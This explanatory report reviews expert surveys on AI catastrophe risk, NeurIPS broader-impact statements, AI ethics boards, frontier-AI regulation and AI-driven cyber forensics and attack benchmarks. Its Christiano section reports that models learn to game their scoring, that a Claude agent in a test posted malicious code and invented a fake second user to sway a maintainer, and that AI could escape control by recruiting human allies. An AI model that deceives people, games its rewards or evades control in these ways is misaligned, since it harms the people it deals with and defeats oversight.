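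For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues consulted a broader group of 272 AI experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Assuming no additional safety measures, the experts estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, compared with 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and 18% for the concentration of power. Financial damage of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, so readers can infer little about existential risk from these estimates. No single risk was among the three greatest concerns of more than 27% of the experts.

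The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about much larger disasters in May and June 2026. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert saw a 10% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 if AI progress is rapid until 2030, and a 2% chance if progress is slow. Forecasters most often expected smaller disasters to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks.

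Specialists in AI risk therefore seem more worried than they were in 2020, although the change in wording may explain some of the difference. They still disagree about how a catastrophe would happen, but the concentration of human power, which the 2020 survey did not list separately, has become a major concern.

Christiano sees a much higher risk than these medians indicate. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, an article for Forbes Australia, quotes him warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November. He argued that training rewards AI systems for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the scoring. As an example, he described a Claude agent that posted malicious code during a test and then invented a second user to help persuade the software's maintainer to accept it.

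Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would be in charge and that a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" within three years if development continues as fast as possible. The median respondent in 2020 had put the risk of any existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over 50 years. A week after the first lecture, Christiano told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

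Christiano's view of how a takeover would happen has also changed. In 2019 he doubted that there would be a sudden coup, but he now fears that AI could improve very rapidly and escape human control in the process. This is closer to the scenario that most respondents in 2020 had come to see as less likely. But according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he also described how AI systems could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people, which a respondent in 2020 would have had trouble fitting into a single category. His warning is one expert's judgement and does not show what the field as a whole believes, but it carries weight because he devised two of the survey's scenarios.

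### What researchers disclosed about their own work

Carlier helped to study the public ethics statements in which machine learning researchers in general described the effects of their own work. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, both good and bad. Researchers could write "not applicable" if their work was very theoretical. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and reviewers could refer worrying papers to a team of ethics experts.

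Ashurst and colleagues extracted the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and recorded each paper's subject and its authors' institutions. They treated any statement longer than 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones to see which authors had opted out. They counted 185 opt-outs, or 10% of papers, including 45 of the 74 short statements that were ambiguous. If they had classed the ambiguous statements differently, the rate would still have been between about 7% and 11%.

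Opting out was most common in theory, at 25% of papers, and least common in work on the social aspects of machine learning, at 1%. The other 75% of theory papers included a statement, although their authors could probably have opted out. The median statement was 138 words long. The longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions.

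Ashurst and colleagues compared the attention that authors gave to benefits and harms by counting synonyms. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. For "strength" and "limitation", the averages were 1.3 and 0.6. The researchers called this measure crude, because a writer may mention a use in healthcare as a benefit without using any positive word. "Positive" and "negative" are also technical terms in machine learning, which adds noise. But an earlier study by other researchers, who had read 300 of the statements closely, also found that some authors left out harms or denied that there were any.

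The most common themes were privacy, fairness, robustness and safety. None of the 30 most frequent words about society refers specifically to a catastrophe of the kind in the 2020 survey, although "risk" and "safety" could sometimes have meant one. The questions partly explain the contrast. The survey asked specialists to imagine the worst, while the conference asked authors about one paper at a time, and few individual papers could plausibly lead to an existential catastrophe.

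Authors also had reasons to keep their statements brief and favourable. The conference set no quality standard, and in a separate survey most authors said they had spent less than two hours on theirs. Some seem to have confused the requirement with the impact sections of grant applications, which usually ask for benefits. Employers may have influenced the statements too, though the study could not measure how much. A third of the papers had authors from both universities and companies, and 13% had at least one author from Google.

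NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021 and introduced a checklist on which authors stated whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society. Any such discussion counted towards the page limit, although the conference allowed an extra page for this and other new requirements. It could also appear anywhere in the paper, which made it harder to collect and compare. Ashurst and colleagues thought that one year with so little guidance was too short a trial to judge what impact statements could achieve. They recommended clearer expectations and better incentives for any future requirement.

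Carlier was also one of many co-authors on RAFT (2021), a benchmark that tests how well language models sort real-world texts into categories after seeing a few labelled examples. One task is to recognise whether a NeurIPS impact statement mentions a harmful use of the research.

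## Policy proposals and business practice: rules for AI companies and AI in cyber defence

NeurIPS asked researchers to describe possible harms, which does not by itself prevent them. Two of Carlier's later papers look at how to make AI companies act on risks, one through committees that the companies set up themselves and the other through law.

### Ethics boards

An ethics board is a group whose job is to promote ethical behaviour in an organisation. Google announced one for AI in 2019 and shut it down a week later, after protests over two of its members. Axon, which makes Tasers, kept its board for three years. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-carrying drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the eleven members resigned.

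In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett and colleagues draw on these failures and on boards at Meta, Microsoft and DeepMind to set out the choices a company faces when designing such a board.

| Choice | Main options | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Advise the directors, oversee model releases and publications, help assess risks, review risk management, interpret ethics principles, or hear from whistleblowers | An adviser has influence only if the directors care about risk |
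| Legal structure | A separate organisation under contract, or a team or committee of employees | Outsiders are more independent, while insiders learn more but managers can disband them |
| Members | Appointment by the directors or a special committee; full-time, part-time or occasional work; paid or unpaid | Badly chosen members can destroy the board, as at Google |
| Decisions | Size of majority and quorum, regular or emergency meetings, binding or advisory votes | A quorum that is too high makes inaction more likely |
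| Resources | Money from the company, a trust or philanthropists; information from managers or the board's own enquiries; outside experts | Direct funding gives the company a hold over the board |

Only Meta's Oversight Board could make binding decisions. It rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta funds it several years ahead through a trust. An AI company would give up much more if it let outsiders block the release of a new model, and Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to agree to that. Companies are therefore most willing to create the boards they can most easily ignore. Members of Axon's board could embarrass the company by resigning, but they could not stop the drones.

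The paper recommends no single design. It treats a board as an extra layer of protection, and warns that other teams may check risks less carefully if they count on the board to do it. There were too few boards to study to show that any design reduces risk, so the paper is more useful as a checklist than as an argument for having a board.

### Principles before rules

The 2024 chapter *From Principles to Rules* discusses how specific the law should be. A rule for motorways might forbid driving faster than 70 miles per hour, while a principle would require a reasonable speed. Drivers know in advance what the rule allows, and a camera can enforce it, but it permits 70 in thick fog. The principle covers fog, but someone has to judge what is reasonable in each case. For AI, "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is a principle, and a requirement to follow a particular test procedure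 before release is a rule.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles. Regulators and independent experts should closely watch how companies apply them, and governments should urgently build their own expertise. As good practices emerge, lawmakers can turn more of the principles into rules.

They favour this order because nobody yet knew which practices would make a frontier model safe enough, and most of the people who might find out worked for the developers. Testers, for example, must use tools, careful instructions and extra training to find out what a model can do, and the best method varies between models. A law that fixed one method would soon be out of date. Companies can also satisfy a rule while defeating its purpose, as Volkswagen did when it cheated on emissions tests for its diesel cars.

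The chapter applies this reasoning to nine safety practices and finds that some suit more specific rules than others. Reporting rules can already be quite specific, because governments know what information they need and companies have reasons to withhold it. Rules on securing model weights can be moderately specific, because attacks aimed specifically at AI systems are poorly understood but national security agencies have long experience of keeping out spies.

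The weakness is that companies first decide what "safe" means, although the authors believe that companies' interests differ from the public's. They propose oversight to address this. A developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Some regulators might even work permanently in developers' offices. The authors acknowledge that regulators lack expertise and information, but argue that assessing a company's practices is much easier than prescribing them, and that outside experts can help. This is plausible when a safety case has obvious gaps, but less so when it depends on tests that only the company knows how to run.

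American nuclear regulation developed in the opposite order, from detailed rules towards principles. According to the chapter, nuclear regulators began with more expertise than the industry, which is not true of AI.

Two state laws now follow part of this advice. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

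As the chapter recommended, both laws set firm rules for reporting and leave developers much more freedom over their safety measures. They provide less of the close oversight that was supposed to make this freedom acceptable. Publishing a weak framework lets outsiders criticise it, but does not by itself make the company improve it.

### Carlier's case for AI in cyber defence

Carlier also gives the security of model weights as one of the reasons for his company, Asymmetric Security. When it launched, he called the theft of model weights "one of the most consequential security risks facing the West". A thief who copies the weights gets the model for a fraction of what it cost to train and can remove its safeguards.

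In early 2026, Carlier told Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, that by his estimate about 80% of cyberattacks come from fairly unskilled amateurs and criminals. More organised gangs lock a company's files and demand a ransom, so they want the victim to notice quickly. Government spies who steal research want to stay hidden, and some have gone unnoticed for decades.

Most detection software is bad at finding quiet intruders because it applies fixed rules, such as raising an alarm when someone logs in from a new country. An employee on holiday sets off the alarm, but a thief who copies a few files a week may not. Analysts sort through the alarms quickly and pass a small number on for digital forensics, the detailed investigation of logs and other traces. A forensic investigator with enough time could probably tell the traveller from the thief, but such investigators are scarce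 and expensive. Carlier said that CrowdStrike, a leading firm in the field, has only about 60 who can do the deepest investigations. Companies therefore use forensics mainly after they discover a breach.

Cheap AI labour could change how often companies investigate their own systems. Carlier prefers to ask what a company would do with a hundred times as much skilled labour, and thinks it is a mistake to ask only which human tasks AI can take over. He thinks the company would investigate its systems almost continuously, at little more than the cost of the computing.

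Carlier does not expect AI to become good at this without deliberate effort. He uses "AGI" for AI that can fully replace a remote worker, and he thought models had not reached that level because they were brilliant at some tasks but could not complete long series of others. He blamed much of this unevenness on reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results. This method works best where a computer can check the result, as in coding and mathematics.

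Attackers benefit from the same method, since a model can practise breaking into a system and the result can be checked. Defenders have far less to practise on, because companies rarely share the logs of a break-in and few people can judge whether an investigation reached the right answer. Big security companies have little immediate reason to give AI developers the cases they need.

Carlier concludes that someone has to build the data and tests that would improve defensive skills. He compares this to alignment researchers' hope that AI will automate some of their work, and he would like to see similar projects in biosecurity. He thought very few people were attempting work of this kind.

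### Investigating a hacked email account

Asymmetric Security began with break-ins to email accounts, which Carlier considers some of the simplest cases. Suppose a finance manager's account sends a customer new bank details, and the customer unknowingly pays a thief. An investigator first downloads the account's logs. If they show logins from London and Toronto ten minutes apart, at least one was probably not the manager's. The investigator finds the earliest suspicious login and checks whether the intruder then got into other accounts.

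Next, the investigator works out what the intruder did. The investigator can use the logs to see which emails the intruder read, sent or deleted, and which shared files they opened. Intruders often create an inbox rule, for example one that deletes the customer's replies before the manager sees them. The investigator also checks whether the intruder still has access and looks for how they first got in, such as a fake message that tricked the manager into revealing a password.

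At Asymmetric Security, an AI agent makes the first pass through the logs and human investigators check its reasoning. Carlier said the investigators need to change the result substantially in a minority of cases. He also said that unmodified models are about 90% accurate on these simple cases, and that investigations that would otherwise take two days to a week take a few hours on the company's platform. A promotional article on VentureBeat, which its newsroom did not write, gives the usual time as 7 to 10 days. The investor Entrepreneur First advertises the service at half the cost of other firms. All these figures come from the company or its promoters.

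Carlier did not say exactly what the 90% measures. If it applies to each finding, and a case needs ten independent findings, the model will get all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). At 99% accuracy per finding, that rises to about 90%. Small improvements in accuracy per finding therefore make a large difference to how often the whole case is right. Carlier expects to need human reviewers for the foreseeable future.

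### The business behind the argument

The company announced $4.2 million in funding in January 2026, in a round led by Susa Ventures. Arghire reports that it wants to expand into investigating ransomware, state attacks and disloyal employees. Most of its customers come through cyber insurers, which keep lists of approved investigators and call one in when a client is hacked. Each case brings in money and shows the company what real attacks look like. Carlier said CrowdStrike started similarly, selling investigations for about two years before it had a product.

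Carlier has a commercial interest in his argument. The scarcity of private data makes his company's cases more valuable, and he said that sharing tests based on them with AI developers could bring "big contracts". He estimated the market for responding to attacks at about $40 billion and for detecting them at several hundred billion, so the company has much more to gain if forensics becomes continuous.

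### Two objections from Labenz

Labenz suspected that anyone trained to investigate break-ins would also be good at committing them, and that the same would be true of AI models. Carlier replied that forensic investigators and hackers are quite separate communities with limited overlap in skills. He expected this to hold for models too, at least until they can keep learning on the job and improve at everything quickly.

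The comparison with humans is weak evidence, because people specialise partly for lack of time and a model has no such limit. Investigators also know which traces reveal an intruder, and an intruder could use that knowledge to avoid leaving them.

But attackers may not need help from models trained in forensics, which is a better defence of Carlier's project than the one he gave. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, believes that attack skills increasingly emerge from general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If that is right, attackers will improve even if nobody trains models in forensics, and only defenders will miss out.

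Labenz also asked whether forensics would still matter if AI could write code with a mathematical proof that it is secure. Carlier welcomed such work but doubted it would be enough, because intruders have other ways in. He estimated that 70% to 80% of attacks begin by deceiving people. Strict security also slows down work, whereas forensics can run in the background. For instance, an AI company can limit how much data leaves the computers that hold its model weights, but this is inconvenient for its staff.

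His reply is convincing for email fraud, where a thief with a genuine password may not need to exploit a flaw in the code. But for attacks that depend on such flaws, more secure code would leave fewer break-ins to investigate.

### How quickly AI attackers improved

Carlier told Labenz that AI had not yet greatly helped attackers but soon would. Tests later that year supported his prediction. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network built by AISI. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

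In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then outpaced the projections. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges in a test that included attacks on real software and hardware, up from 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

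Irregular also tested whether a model could carry out an attack from start to finish, adapting its plan and recovering when a step failed. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also solved 20 of 22 narrower tasks at least once.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for the model's cyber abilities. The company reserves this rating for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal.

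Carlier was therefore right about what the models would soon be able to do. He also predicted that many more people would be able to carry out moderately sophisticated attacks such as ransomware, but these tests do not establish that. A criminal using a public version would also have to get around OpenAI's safeguards, which the company has tested more heavily.

GPT-6 Astra's success against real software and hardware supports Carlier's view that hardening a system will not keep every intruder out. But AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so its results don't show whether a forensic investigator, human or AI, would have caught the models in time.

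### How well AI defends

Models have done much worse in some tests of defence than Carlier's 90% would suggest. In April 2026 the security company Simbian tested 11 models on records of real attacks, and none passed (Williams, *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 found 46% of the attack evidence on average (TechIntelPro, *Simbian Benchmark Finds Frontier LLMs Fail at Cyber Defense Out-of-the-Box*, 2026). Simbian sells AI security products, so it benefits if unmodified models look inadequate.

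*SecRespond* (2026) tests the kind of work that continuous forensics would require. Its researchers gave 23 models copies of the disks from ten compromised cloud computers and the alerts from a security product. The models reliably found the problems the alerts pointed to but struggled to find silent intrusions. No model fully detected and repaired the damage on any of the computers.

These results are consistent with Carlier's figure, which applies to simple email cases. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if models did nearly as well on more open-ended cases. The results support his claim that defensive skills are lagging, but they show that AI is far from being able to run the continuous investigations he has in mind.

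His claim about speed has more support. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, describes a live demonstration in which an AI system investigated a compromised computer in 14 minutes, work that usually takes an analyst a day. SANS also warns that a fast answer nobody can trust is worse than a slow one. Cisco Talos' *Choose your fighter* compared 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on a log analysis task. More reasoning often raised the cost without improving the results, and sometimes made them worse. The paper advises security teams to weigh consistency heavily when choosing a model.

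Reliability becomes even more important when forensics runs all the time, because almost every account in a routine check is clean, whereas after a known breach an investigator already has good reason to think something is wrong. Suppose a company checks 10,000 email accounts, of which 10 are compromised, and the AI classifies each account correctly 90% of the time. It will find 9 of the 10 compromised accounts and wrongly flag 999 clean ones. At 99.9% accuracy, there would be about 10 false alarms. Carlier criticises current detection software for its false alarms, and an AI investigator with 90% accuracy would have the same problem.

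Researchers outside his company are also building tests for defensive work, including *SIR-Bench* (2026), which measures how deeply AI agents investigate incidents, and *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026). DFIR-Metric, a public set of test questions on digital forensics, appeared in 2025, before his interview. The field is less neglected than he suggested, though public tests may still lack the variety of real cases that his company sees. Asymmetric Security builds its own tests from real attacks but appears not to have published any results, so outsiders cannot compare its 90% with results from the public tests.
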